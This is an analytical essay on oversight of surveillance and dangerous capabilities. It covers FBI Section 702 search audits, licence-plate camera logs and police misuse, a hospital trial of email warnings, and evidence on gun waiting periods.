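The DOJ Office of the Inspector General most clearly credited the change of default for the drop in searches. The number fell directly after the change, and the surveillance court wrote in April 2022 that it could see no other apparent explanation. Opting in takes only a single click, but that was enough to deter many employees because they had never wanted the data, so *V* in the earlier model was close to zero.

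The evidence for requiring lawyers to approve batch jobs is nearly as strong. Reviewers found tens of thousands of improper searches in batch jobs from 2019 to 2021, but they have found only two that failed the standard since the FBI extended the rule to every batch job in September 2023. The number of jobs also fell, from 51 in the spring of 2022 to none in the winter of 2023–24, then rose to ten a year later. Approval takes little work relative to the harm it can prevent, because a lawyer can check hundreds of searches by reading one request.

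The Inspector General relied on the error rate as evidence about written reasons. The share of reviewed searches that failed the standard fell from 9.4 per cent in 2021 to 3.1 per cent in 2022 and below 1 per cent in the year after the 2024 law. Requiring employees to state the facts supporting a search probably makes them consider whether they have such facts. Written reasons also give auditors something to check, which raises *p*, the chance of a sanction. But training, the new default and lawyers' approval were introduced over the same period, and the Inspector General did not try to measure each rule's separate effect.

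In the year from 20 April 2024, Justice Department lawyers reviewed about 9,089 searches that the FBI had labelled as being about Americans, a figure that includes duplicates. They found that 127, or 1.4 per cent, broke a rule. Of these, 68 failed the standard itself:

- In 37 cases, the employee had mistyped a term.
- In 13, the employee had searched more broadly than the lawyer had approved.
- In 18, the employee did not have enough facts.

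Another 49 searches met the standard but lacked a lawyer's approval. This shows that the approval rule relies partly on people choosing to follow it, although nearly half of these searches took place in the rule's first two months.

The audits cover every search only if employees label their searches correctly. Reviewers also sampled 10,667 searches labelled as about foreigners and found that 64 were about Americans. In 57 of these, the employee had skipped the required approval. The mislabelling rate of 0.6 per cent is low, but nobody reviews most searches in this category.

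It is harder to tell how often the approvers refuse, because the FBI keeps no record of failed requests. Paul Abbate, the Deputy Director until January 2025, said he had turned down several sensitive requests, and another witness remembered "two or three". The Inspector General recommended keeping a record, which could be a simple spreadsheet, but the FBI declined, saying it would take resources without adding any privacy protection. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate an approval rate like the one courts publish for warrants, though even that rate is a weak measure.

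The penalties have been mild in practice. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI decided more than 800 cases, found negligence in six and referred one employee for possible deliberate or reckless misconduct. The Inspector General thought the penalties had probably improved compliance. A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), describes immediate suspension of access for staff involved in an improper search, but the Inspector General found that suspension was not automatic and that officials sometimes waived it for typing errors.

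One of the reforms in the 2024 law banned searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, except to protect life or to meet legal duties to preserve or disclose evidence. Since 2018, the FBI had needed a court order before reading the results of certain searches of this kind. By September 2021 it had never applied for one, although the Justice Department had reported several violations. If an employee now selects that purpose, the software blocks the search. Justice Department lawyers told the Inspector General that improper searches of this kind had effectively ended. The ban did more than the court-order rule, which the FBI had ignored, but much of the difference may come from the software. An employee can still get past the block by claiming to want foreign intelligence, and only a reviewer would notice. Searches under the disclosure exception rose from 113 in 2024 to 1,081 in 2025. ODNI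 says this figure can vary with the number and type of court cases.

All these findings cover a single year and leave out searches that the FBI did not record. The Inspector General also relied on the Justice Department's legal judgements instead of rechecking the searches.

### Searches that nobody counted

A filter in the FBI's main database let an employee looking at a foreign target's messages open a list of everyone in contact with that target, pick a name and see only the messages involving that person. If the person was an American, this amounted to a search about an American, but the software did not log it, prompt for a reason or require a lawyer's approval.

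Justice Department lawyers learned of the filter around August 2024. They told the surveillance court, concluded after several months that using the filter counted as a search, and had the FBI switch it off in early 2025. Later that year, the FBI restored a version that records each use and applies the usual rules.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a favourable account of the programme, stresses that the filter only narrowed data. The Justice Department's lawyers similarly reasoned that if the original search met the standard, most uses of the filter would have too. That is plausible, since the employee could already have scrolled through the same messages. But picking out an American's messages is the step the rules were meant to control, and without records nobody can check the lawyers' estimate.

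No one can say how much the filter changes the totals, either. If, hypothetically, 1,500 employees each used it on one American a week, that would add up to 78,000 uses a year, fourteen times the published count for 2024. If they rarely used it, the published count would be nearly right. Employees may also have used the filter more as ordinary searches became more burdensome, in which case part of the recorded fall is only a change of method. Goitein (2026), a longtime critic of the programme at the Brennan Center, accepted in testimony to Congress that official findings suggest a lower rate of violations, but called the untracked searches "an enormous caveat".

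The problem seems to have outlasted the first filter. In March 2026, the surveillance court issued an opinion that remains classified. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), which draws on newspaper reports, the opinion revealed that the FBI used another, similar filter, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and CIA had such tools too. The American Prospect (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reported that the court told agencies to re-engineer the tools to follow the rules for searches about Americans. Until the government publishes the opinion, outsiders cannot tell how many searches it concerns. If the reports are right, the 2025 figures are also incomplete.

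The large fall from 2021 to 2022 is easier to trust, because the new default explains it and the fall followed immediately. The exact level since 2024 is unknown.

### Searches that staff may have avoided

Witnesses from the FBI and the Justice Department told the Inspector General that the rules had led some employees to stop running searches they should have run. The witnesses blamed the forms, the fear of punishment, and "audit fatigue", the weariness of answering two sets of auditors about the same search. Some staff spoke of "FISA jail", after the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which contains Section 702. Many searches find nothing, which makes the effort seem even less worthwhile.

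This evidence is weak. Employees who ran searches said they had heard of others who were reluctant, but none said they were reluctant themselves. Nobody had analysed why the numbers fell, and the Inspector General reported no specific threat that the FBI had missed as a result. But missed threats are hard to find, because there is no record of what a search would have shown if nobody ran it. The earlier model predicts some losses of this kind. An employee takes the full punishment for an improper search but receives little of the public benefit from a useful one, so even a small chance of punishment can deter a search that is worthwhile for the country.

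The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is a federal watchdog. Its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) treats the 87 per cent fall in searches from 2023 to 2025 as a sign that the reforms deter unnecessary searches, but warns that staff may also be avoiding necessary ones. Overall, it judges that the reforms have helped privacy and compliance. PCLOB normally has five members and needs three for a quorum, but it had only one when PCLOB's staff published the report, without a quorum's approval. Critics quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) said that this made the board neither multi-member nor independent.

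The report also shows that searches about politicians, journalists, religious leaders and similar people rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, although these searches need the most scrutiny and approval for some takes weeks or months. Deterrence alone does not explain this increase. Without a record of refusals, it is impossible to tell whether approvers became more lenient or employees had more reason to ask.

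The Just Security analysis draws the opposite policy conclusion from the same decline, arguing that courts can handle warrants for these searches if the FBI runs only a few thousand a year. Most proposals would let an employee first check whether the American had been in contact with a target and require a warrant only to read the messages. By the government's figures, this would remove between 62 and 98 per cent of the applications. For the 7,413 terms used in 2025, that would leave between about 150 and 2,800 applications, compared with the 278 orders that the surveillance court issued on individual applications that year. The upper figure would require a much larger court, though one application could cover several terms for the same person.

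They also argue that a warrant rule would cure excessive caution. An employee whose application fell short would get a refusal instead of a disciplinary case, and the FBI could drop some of its internal checks. Moving the risk of error from the employee to the judge would remove one deterrent, but applying to a court takes more work than filling in a form for an office lawyer, so staff who now avoid the form might avoid the court too. Utah's review times also suggest that a judge might not read the application closely.

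### The auditors

Internal rules depend on someone checking them. The FBI created its Office of Internal Auditing in 2020 after earlier failures, but never fully staffed it. During the Inspector General's review, the office's national security unit had three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen posts vacant. A federal hiring freeze in January 2025 delayed candidates for some of those posts, and the contract that supplied the three contractors was due to end in 2026.

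In March 2025, the FBI told the auditors it would move them into its Inspection Division and abolish their director's post. The director, who held the senior rank of Assistant Director, resigned in April, and an acting section chief took over. The remaining staff said their mission had not changed, but the review ended too soon to show whether the move weakened their work.

The Justice Department's lawyers are the stronger check because they work outside the FBI and report violations to the court. But they cannot access the database directly and depend on logs the FBI sends them, which is how they could review every search in the logs and still miss the filter. The statutory duty to audit every search was due to end by 20 April 2026, and the Inspector General urged the department to continue the audits regardless.

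### The law lapses while collection continues

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress did not renew it, but the government still collects messages under it. Existing court orders remain valid until their own end dates, and the statute continues to govern them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The FBI's approval rules should therefore still apply. Lawmakers and their aides have said that the surveillance court approved another year of collection in March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports the Brennan Center's calculation that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

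After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target. With nearly 350,000 targets, that requirement would end most of the programme, as a ban would.

The dispute over renewal is largely about who should approve searches. In 2024, a proposal to require warrants failed by one vote in the House of Representatives. On 18 November 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to revive the programme through the annual defence bill. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) named Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner among those pushing for renewal before newly elected members take their seats. More than 25 civil society groups objected to using the defence bill and asked for a court order before anyone searches for Americans'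 private messages. As of early December, Congress had still not renewed the statute.

### A written explanation for each police stop

The FBI's rules were introduced so close together that their effects are hard to separate. The effect of a single rule is easier to isolate at the New York Police Department, which changed one requirement on a known date. Officers who stopped people on suspicion of a crime had long recorded their reasons mainly by ticking boxes on a form, such as one for "furtive movements". In March 2013, a senior commander ordered them to describe the reasons for each stop in their own words and submit the description to a supervisor.

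Jonathan Mummolo studied the order in *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* (2018). He used an interrupted time series, a method for detecting whether an outcome shifts suddenly when a rule changes. He measured accuracy as the share of stops that produced evidence of the suspected crime, such as a weapon when an officer suspected someone of carrying one. That share jumped as soon as the order took effect. Officers told Mummolo that they took the order as a sign that their superiors were watching more closely and that they became more cautious about whom they stopped.

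Recorded stops fell steeply over the same period, from about 533,000 in 2012 to 192,000 in 2013 and 46,000 in 2014. The order does not explain all of that fall, since stops were already declining in 2012 and a federal trial over the practice began within weeks of the order. The sudden rise in accuracy is stronger evidence of the order's effect, because a gradual decline in stops would not produce it. But the trial may have contributed to that rise too, and recorded accuracy would also rise if officers simply stopped writing up stops that found nothing. A court-appointed monitor later found that officers were failing to record some stops.

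Greater accuracy can also mean that police find fewer weapons. In an invented example, officers make 1,000 stops and find 30 weapons before the order, then make 300 stops and find 20 after it. The success rate more than doubles, from 3 to 6.7 per cent, and 690 fewer people go through a fruitless stop, but the police find ten fewer weapons. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm the stops and the weapons do.

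### Approval that hardware enforces

FBI employees could run searches without a lawyer's approval, and did so 49 times in a year. The US military wanted to rule out unapproved actions with nuclear weapons. Its two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon or its critical controls. Both people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the launch centres for Minuteman missiles, the designers built the rule into the equipment. Two officers had to turn keys at the same moment, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch also normally required a second crew, in another centre, to do the same.

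A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. President John F. Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because allied forces had close access to them. The people holding the weapon do not have the code, so even if they all agree to use it, they still need higher command to send the code.

That protection depends on keeping the code secret. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force's Strategic Air Command had set the launch locks on those missiles to eight zeros because it feared that codes would delay a launch in wartime. He recalled a checklist that told crews to make sure the panel showed only zeros, and said the practice lasted until 1977. If he was right, for years the locks could not have stopped anyone who had read the checklist. The Air Force told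 Congress in 2014 that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. No published record of the settings has resolved the dispute.

Even a working lock tests only whether an order is authentic. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's consent, and the officers who turn the keys verify the order without judging whether it is wise. In 1973, while training as a launch officer, Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

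## Logs: recording each use and its reason

A log doesn't block any use, unlike a warrant requirement or a coded missile lock, but it takes the user only a few seconds and can cover millions of uses that no gatekeeper would have time to consider. It can also expose patterns that a gatekeeper would miss. A supervisor who approves requests one at a time sees a single plausible search, but someone who reads several months of entries can see that an officer in Deer Park, Texas, looked up the same number plate 165 times. That case is one of 197 incidents involving licence-plate readers listed in the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). The institute is a law firm that is suing two cities over these cameras.

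### From an entry to a sanction

An improper search costs the user something only if the system records it, somebody reads the entry, the reader recognises it as misuse, and an employer or court then acts. In the earlier model, *p* is the chance of a sanction, so

*p* = P(recorded) × P(read) × P(recognised) × P(punished),

where each probability assumes that the steps before it have happened. The figures below are invented.

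| Step | Neglected log | Well-reviewed log |
|---|---|---|
| The system records the search | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Somebody reads the entry | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| The reader recognises misuse | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Somebody punishes the user | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Chance of a sanction, *p* | 0.0019 | 0.19 |

With the neglected log, about one improper search in 500 leads to punishment. The officer in the earlier example valued a month of tracking a former partner at $3,000 and stood to lose a career worth $100,000. The expected sanction is $190 with the neglected log and $19,000 with the well-reviewed one. Because the probabilities multiply, improving one step does little if the probability at another is close to zero. For example, an agency gains little from reading every entry if officers write "investigation" as the reason for every search.

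Repeated misuse ought to be easier to catch. At the neglected log's 0.19 per cent chance of punishment per search, someone who ran 600 improper searches would have a 68 per cent chance of being punished, if the searches were independent. But an agency that never opens its log will miss all 600. An officer in Lufkin, Texas, faces 100 felony counts after allegedly searching more than 10,000 times for an ex-girlfriend and people she knew. Even at 0.19 per cent per search, punishment would be expected after about 500 searches on average.

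### What police typed into the box

An automated licence-plate reader is a roadside camera that records the plate, time and place of each passing car. The best-known American supplier, Flock Safety, has installed more than 120,000 of them and serves about 7,000 law enforcement agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). An officer who enters a plate can see where cameras have recorded the car, including those of other agencies that share their data. Flock's system lets officers search without a warrant but requires them to give a reason. For years they typed the reason into a blank text box, and a case number was optional.

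Each agency can see a log of its own searches and a "network audit" of searches that outside agencies ran on its cameras. Because many agencies share their data nationally, a single search can appear in thousands of network audits. A public records request to one small town can therefore reveal what police across the country typed when they searched.

Many of the reasons logged for searches of Flock camera data were uninformative. In Wisconsin Examiner's *Waukesha Sheriff’s Flock Cameras Raise Questions* (2025), Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, described a set of 11.4 million searches made over six months. The only reason entered was the word "investigation" for about 14.5 per cent of them, or 1.65 million, and a string of dots for 22,743. In *The High Crime of “LMAO”* (2026), Alajaji and Maass describe an officer in Goshen who searched the data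 of 82,413 cameras and gave the reason as "idk", short for "I don't know". EFF also found more than 6,300 searches marked "TBD", according to Tech Times UK's *A Cop Searched 19,000 Flock Cameras Across 1,558 Cities. His Reason* (2026).

A search may be proper even if the logged reason is useless. A spokesman for the Waukesha sheriff told the Wisconsin Examiner that "investigation" covered everything from missing people to stolen cars, and that deputies documented their searches in case reports. An officer who types "LMAO" may be investigating a real theft and resent having to fill in the form. The jokes are better evidence that nobody was reading the log, since a supervisor who glanced at it would have noticed them. In Norfolk, Virginia, one officer repeatedly entered "la la la la" without anyone noticing, according to the Institute for Justice. An officer in the city of Waukesha entered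 only a full stop as the reason for nearly 400 searches, and the department provided extra training after a reporter asked about it.

Even when outsiders read the logs, few if any officers faced meaningful discipline, though a few received counselling. EFF found this when it contacted the departments, according to Landymore (2026) in *Cops Are Giving Complete Nonsense Reasons to Search Thousands of Flock Cameras*.

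Misuse can be hard to recognise from a log, even for a diligent reviewer. *Seven Searches in Milton* (2026), from DeFlock The USA, a site that campaigns against licence-plate cameras, is about a detective who lost his job after looking up his wife's plate seven times. His lawyer says it was a medical emergency. The entries would look the same whether or not that is true, so a reviewer has to investigate outside the log.

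A log can show how a system was used even when the rules on that use are unclear. School police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches in 15 months to check whether pupils lived in the district, according to EFF. These made up over half of all their searches, and school officials defend them. The log revealed the practice, but a reviewer can call it misuse only if a rule forbids it.

Sharing makes recognition even harder, because the agency that owns the cameras doesn't have the case files of the agency that searched them. DeFlock The USA's *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026) describes a South Carolina town that has civilian audits and software that looks for odd patterns, but neither covers the outside agencies that search the town's cameras.

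### Searches for immigration enforcement

The biggest revelation from the logs concerned Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. ICE had no contract with Flock, but it could ask local police to search on its behalf. 404 Media, a technology news site, obtained the network audit of the police department in Danville, Illinois. It showed that officers from across the country had searched Danville's cameras and entered reasons such as "immigration", "ICE" and "ICE WARRANT".

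Other logs led to more disclosures. UW Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) found that at least eight agencies in Washington state had shared their networks directly with the US Border Patrol during 2025. The audits also suggested that the Border Patrol had "back door" access to the networks of at least ten police departments. In *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025), Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, acknowledged limited pilot projects with two federal agencies and said that some of the company's public statements had been inaccurate. Flock had consulted the same audit logs to find out what had happened.

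The logs exposed the practice but had not prevented it, partly because many of the officers probably saw nothing to hide. Helping ICE was lawful in some of their states, and their supervisors had no reason to punish it. The objection came from the places that owned the cameras, where residents opposed such use or laws restricted it, but those places had no authority over officers in other states.

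In June 2025, Flock introduced a tool that withheld Illinois camera data when the written reason suggested a purpose that Illinois law forbids. This kind of filter stops only officers who disclose a forbidden purpose. The ACLU of Maine, a civil liberties group, says the tool doesn't work because police so often enter vague terms such as "investigation".

404 Media reported that after records became public, warnings circulated among police advising officers to be as vague as permissible about why they used Flock. A fall in entries marked "immigration" could therefore mean that officers ran fewer such searches or that they were less candid about them. The published counts are best read as minimums, because some searches may be logged under vaguer reasons.

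### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In late 2025, Flock began replacing the text box for search reasons with a menu of standard reasons. EFF called the change a loss for transparency, and TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches with answers like "LMAO"* (2026) reports that many officers now choose "other". The FBI made the opposite change in 2021, replacing a menu with a text box.

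The menu's one advantage is that software can count and block standard categories. A January 2026 audit from an Indiana university listed 38 searches by Florida's wildlife police under immigration headings, according to 404 Media. But blocking depends on the software working. Cleveland had switched on filters against immigration searches, yet its logs showed 163 of them in the same month, Landes reports in *Cleveland Flock Surveillance Network Used for Immigration Searches Despite Safeguards*. The city blamed a Flock error involving misclassified fire department drones.

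The larger changes came on 13 August 2026, about a week after the *Washington Post* reported that at least 50 officers had faced accusations, charges or convictions over misuse of plate readers. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, promised two main requirements for all police customers by the end of the year:

- Every search will need a case code, which had been an option since July 2025. Officers can skip it in an emergency, but an administrator must then review the search.
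- Every agency will have to use Audit Assistance, software that looks for abnormal searches. Flock will also suspend a user whose activity meets its criteria until an administrator has reviewed it.

A case code makes misuse easier to recognise because a reviewer can open the case file and check whether the plate belongs there, even if an officer has entered the number of a real but unrelated case. Flock's Audit Assistance, introduced in April 2026, makes it far more likely that each entry is examined. About a third of agencies had adopted it by August. It looks for signs such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of activity at night, and Techlicious also lists the use of several case numbers for the same plate.

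Rankin and Lauer (2026) report in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* that Savannah's police department fired six employees in August and said it had learned of the misuse through Flock's audit function. The sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credited Audit Assistance with uncovering misuse by three deputies. A large share of the incidents listed by the Institute for Justice date from July to September 2026, and many of those entries mention an audit. The most likely explanation is that agencies began looking for misuse, since nothing suggests that officers suddenly became worse. But reporters were also asking questions that summer, so the software can't be the only cause.

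These cases show that review finds misuse, but also that the existence of a log had not deterred the people who were caught. Whether the new review will deter others depends partly on who does it. In some small towns the administrator is the police chief, and the Institute for Justice lists a Georgia chief who tracked an ex-girlfriend and her daughter roughly 600 times. The Institute for Justice (2026) also argues, based on its Norfolk lawsuit, that audits fail if the staff responsible for them are overstretched. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project welcomed the case codes but wanted evidence that Audit Assistance works before it replaces human auditors.

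State legislatures have moved in two directions. *Police Magazine* reported in April 2026 that five states had passed legislation on plate readers, while EFF warns on its *Deeplinks Blog* that several states have recently passed laws that keep plate-reader records from the public. Some towns have gone beyond audits and removed the capability. By August 2026, a campaigners' tracker listed more than 50 places that had cancelled, suspended or rejected a contract or switched off their cameras since January. Much of the evidence against the cameras came from the logs, so the heaviest penalty resulting from the logs may have fallen on the cameras' supplier.

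### A trial of warnings in a hospital

The best experiment on reading logs took place at a large academic medical centre. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) studied 444 employees whom monitoring software had caught opening patients' records without permission between January and July 2018. The hospital emailed 219 of them the same night to say that it had identified the access and that such access violated privacy. The other 225 received no email. Nobody in either group faced discipline until the trial ended.

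| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further improper accesses | 4 | 326 |

One email thus cut the share of repeat offenders by 95 per cent. The hospital was logging the unwarned employees too, yet two in five of them carried on. Nearly all their later accesses, 313 of 326, involved the same patient as before. These employees had a continuing interest in someone, much like the officers who look up former partners.

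The email told employees that somebody was reading the logs, which raised their own estimate of *p*. That was apparently enough to deter them, even though the email added no penalty. The result may not apply to an officer with a stronger motive. It also covers only people who had already offended once, so it can't show how many first offences a well-known audit would prevent. And if a warned employee switched to a colleague's login, the software might have counted that employee as compliant.

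The study warrants some caution. Culbertson was chief executive of Protenus, the monitoring company that sponsored the trial. The title page calls the trial nonrandomized, but the methods describe a random selection, and the statistical section includes a sentence about hospitals' Medicaid costs that seems to belong to another paper. Still, the counts are simple, and the difference between 4 and 90 people is far too large to be due to chance.

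Other evidence is weaker. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* surveyed staff at one medical centre in Taiwan and found that the certainty of punishment mattered less to those who felt more closely monitored. The survey used a convenience sample and measured intentions rather than behaviour.

Flock's staggered introduction of Audit Assistance lets researchers test how review affects police misuse by comparing early and late adopters. They could measure the share of searches aimed at officers' own relatives and former partners, checking the months before and after adoption in the same way. This would be better than counting disciplinary cases, which rise when detection improves even if misuse falls.

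### The log as a sensitive record

A log of searches is also a list of people the police have taken an interest in. Unredacted entries can link a plate to a reason such as drug trafficking, whether or not the driver did anything. 404 Media reported that several agencies exposed millions of surveillance targets by making redaction errors when they released their logs. A website called HaveIBeenFlocked made the data searchable. Flock also let search reasons, and sometimes plates, appear in search engines, according to 404 Media's *Flock Leaked Cops’ License Plate Searches via DuckDuckGo, Bing*.

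The site's creator, Cris van Pelt, defends publication in *Who Watches the Watchers?*. He argues that unredacted logs are the only working check on abuse, and credits them with the charges against a Milwaukee officer. He criticises EFF and the ACLU for supporting legal limits on releasing the logs. Flock responded by removing officers' names and the plates they searched from network audits, starting on 11 December 2025, according to a police reply quoted in HaveIBeenFlocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*. This protects drivers, but a town that shares its cameras can no longer see that one outside officer has searched for the same plate 165 times.

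Keeping camera data for less time can reduce the harm. Flock's new default deletes plate scans after seven days instead of 30, which limits what any search can reveal, but existing customers keep their current periods unless they choose to change. Deleting logs that quickly would destroy evidence of misuse. A deputy in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, searched for a former fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years, and a seven-day log would have shown only the last week of searches. An agency could instead keep log entries until an auditor has reviewed them, then replace each plate number with a code that is always the same for that plate, so that repeated searches remain visible.

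Independent custody means giving the full log to someone other than the police or the supplier, such as a court or a state auditor, and publishing only a redacted version. The custodian could review a police chief's searches as easily as a junior officer's, and could also detect alterations to the log. In *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same*, van Pelt reports that 3 to 7 per cent of Flock's log records change each day between downloads, including their identifiers and timestamps. If that is right, a copy made at the moment of the search would be much better evidence than one downloaded later.

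A custodian would need staff to read the entries, and a second copy of the log could also leak. The custodian would also see only what the system records, which is why the Justice Department's audits missed the FBI's filter. According to HaveIBeenFlocked, Flock does not log searches that its software blocks as problematic, so an officer can pick another reason and try again without leaving a record of the first attempt.

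## Delays: waiting periods, review periods and head starts

A delay doesn't require anyone to read a log or judge a request. But waiting prevents nothing by itself, so its value depends on what happens in the meantime. A delay meant to let the user reconsider works only if the wish to go ahead fades before the wait ends. A delay meant for review works only if the reviewer finishes in time and can refuse. A delay meant to give other people a head start works only if they have a working defence before an attacker gets the capability. One wait can serve several purposes. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* describes American waiting periods for guns as a way both to give people time to calm down and to let police look for straw purchasers, who buy on behalf of someone the law bars from owning a gun.

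### Waiting for the wish to pass

The earlier inequality needs one change to cover reconsideration. Let *V*(*d*) be what the use is still worth to the person after a wait of *d* days. The person goes ahead when

*V*(*d*) > *e* + *p* × *S*.

Suppose an enraged buyer's motive for getting a gun halves each day, while someone planning a murder loses 1 per cent of the motive per day. After five days, the first buyer has 3 per cent of the original motive left and the second has 95 per cent. The planner can also buy the gun early enough that the wait doesn't delay the murder. A cooling-off period should therefore do little to prevent planned harm, and it should also do little to stop anyone who already owns a gun.

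The best-known test is Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*. They followed gun deaths in every American state from 1970 to 2014, a period in which 44 states (counting Washington, D.C.) had a handgun wait at some time, typically of two to seven days. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change over the same years in other states. In simplified form, they estimated

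log(death rate) = state + year + *β* × wait + *γ* × background check + controls.

The state term accounts for lasting differences between states, the year term accounts for nationwide swings, and *β* measures the effect of the wait. For gun homicides, *β* was −0.186, and exp(−0.186) is 0.83, which means about 17 per cent fewer deaths, with an uncertainty range of roughly 5 to 28 per cent. Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11 per cent.

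Several checks support the homicide figure. Killings without guns did not change significantly, so killers apparently did not switch weapons. The estimate stayed negative whichever state the researchers left out. They also found that gun homicides fell 17 per cent under the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait in 19 states between 1994 and 1998.

The Brady result is weaker confirmation than it looks. All 19 states that gained a waiting period also gained background checks under the same law, so separating the effect of the wait from that of the checks depends largely on eight other states that gained checks without a new wait. If the model leaves out the checks, the estimated fall is about 10 per cent and could be due to chance. The suicide result is even less robust, because the fall in gun suicides almost disappeared when Luca and colleagues allowed each state its own long-run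 trend and added their controls.

Later studies disagree about the size of both effects. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimates the effects of six kinds of gun law together and finds that waiting periods have almost no effect on gun homicides from the fifth year onwards. The probability of any reduction is 53 per cent, and a fall of 17 per cent lies outside the study's 95 per cent range. Arnold and Priestley (2025), summarised in ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, found the largest effect on suicides in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) uses county death records from 1959 to 2019.

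| Estimate | Gun homicides | Gun suicides |
|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues, all law changes | −17% | −7 to −11% |
| The same, Brady Act years only | −17% | −6% |
| The same, with state trends and controls | −12% | −1% |
| *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* | −1% | −2% |
| Arnold and Priestley | Not studied | −5% |
| Hadah and colleagues | Not studied | −12% |

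Some of the figures from Hadah and colleagues are hard to reconcile. They report 0.92 fewer gun suicides per 100,000 people overall but 14.4 fewer per 100,000 white people. Because white people make up well over half the population, the second figure would imply a far larger overall fall than the first. After states repealed their waiting periods, gun suicides rose by 4.5 per cent but suicides by other means rose by 12.6 per cent, which suggests that something besides access to guns was changing. Hadah and colleagues also found that each extra day of waiting helped, whereas in the 2017 study two or three days worked as well as four to seven, according to MinnPost's *Study finds that waiting periods for gun purchases save lives* (2017).

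The research organisation RAND has graded the evidence on gun policies for a decade. Its *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) rated the evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides "moderate". RAND's *The Science of Gun Policy* defines that grade as requiring at least two studies with significant effects in the same direction and no contradictory evidence from equally strong studies. The fifth and last scheduled edition, published in January (RAND 2026), covers 207 studies. The increase in confidence that RAND announced was in the evidence on permits to buy a gun, and We Are The Mighty reports that safe-storage laws received the highest grade, "supportive".

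Waits probably prevent some suicides, since the studies consistently find a reduction, though they differ on its size. The evidence for a 17 per cent fall in gun homicides is much weaker. NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, points out that guns traced by federal agents in 2018 had been sold, on average, nearly nine years before the crime. Some guns may still be used within days of purchase, but cooling off alone is unlikely to prevent 17 per cent of gun homicides. A wait could also prevent later killings if some buyers never came back for the gun, but that effect would build up over years, and Luca and colleagues found nearly the whole fall within a year of adoption.

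### Waiting for a reviewer

In April 2015, Dylann Roof tried to buy a pistol in South Carolina. An FBI examiner was still looking for the records of an earlier arrest when the three-business-day review period ended, and the dealer completed the sale. Roof murdered nine people at a church in Charleston two months later, so a cooling-off period of a few days would have made no difference. The FBI later acknowledged that a completed review would have stopped the sale, because Roof had admitted possessing drugs.

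Most background checks take minutes, but if one is unfinished after three business days, the dealer may legally go ahead with the sale by default, as *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* explains. Suppose an office can finish 200 difficult checks a day and receives 250. If the default is approval, 50 buyers a day eventually get their guns without a completed check, and if it is refusal, 50 buyers a day go without, though most of them are probably entitled to a gun. The default therefore determines who bears the burden of the shortage of examiners and who has a reason to lobby for more of them. A government that gets a fixed number of days to test an AI model before release is in the same position as the examiners, unless the release has to wait for its answer.

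Emergency surveillance rules let surveillance begin before a judge reviews it. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the US attorney general can start a wiretap without a court order if there is no time to get one and the facts would justify it. The attorney general must inform a judge of the surveillance court and apply for an order within seven days. If the court refuses, or seven days pass without an order, the wiretap must stop, and the government generally cannot use what it collected, except where someone's life or safety is at risk. Congress set the limit at 24 hours in 1978, then lengthened it to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. In ordinary criminal cases, the limit for emergency wiretaps is 48 hours.

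Here the wiretap must end if the court hasn't approved it by the deadline, which gives the government a reason to file on time. But the deadline also puts pressure on the judge. A judge who doubts an ordinary application can send it back with questions, which only delays the wiretap. If an emergency application arrives on the sixth day, the same questions may shut down a live wiretap during what the government calls an emergency, so the judge may find it easier to approve. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens, because the court does most of its work in secret.

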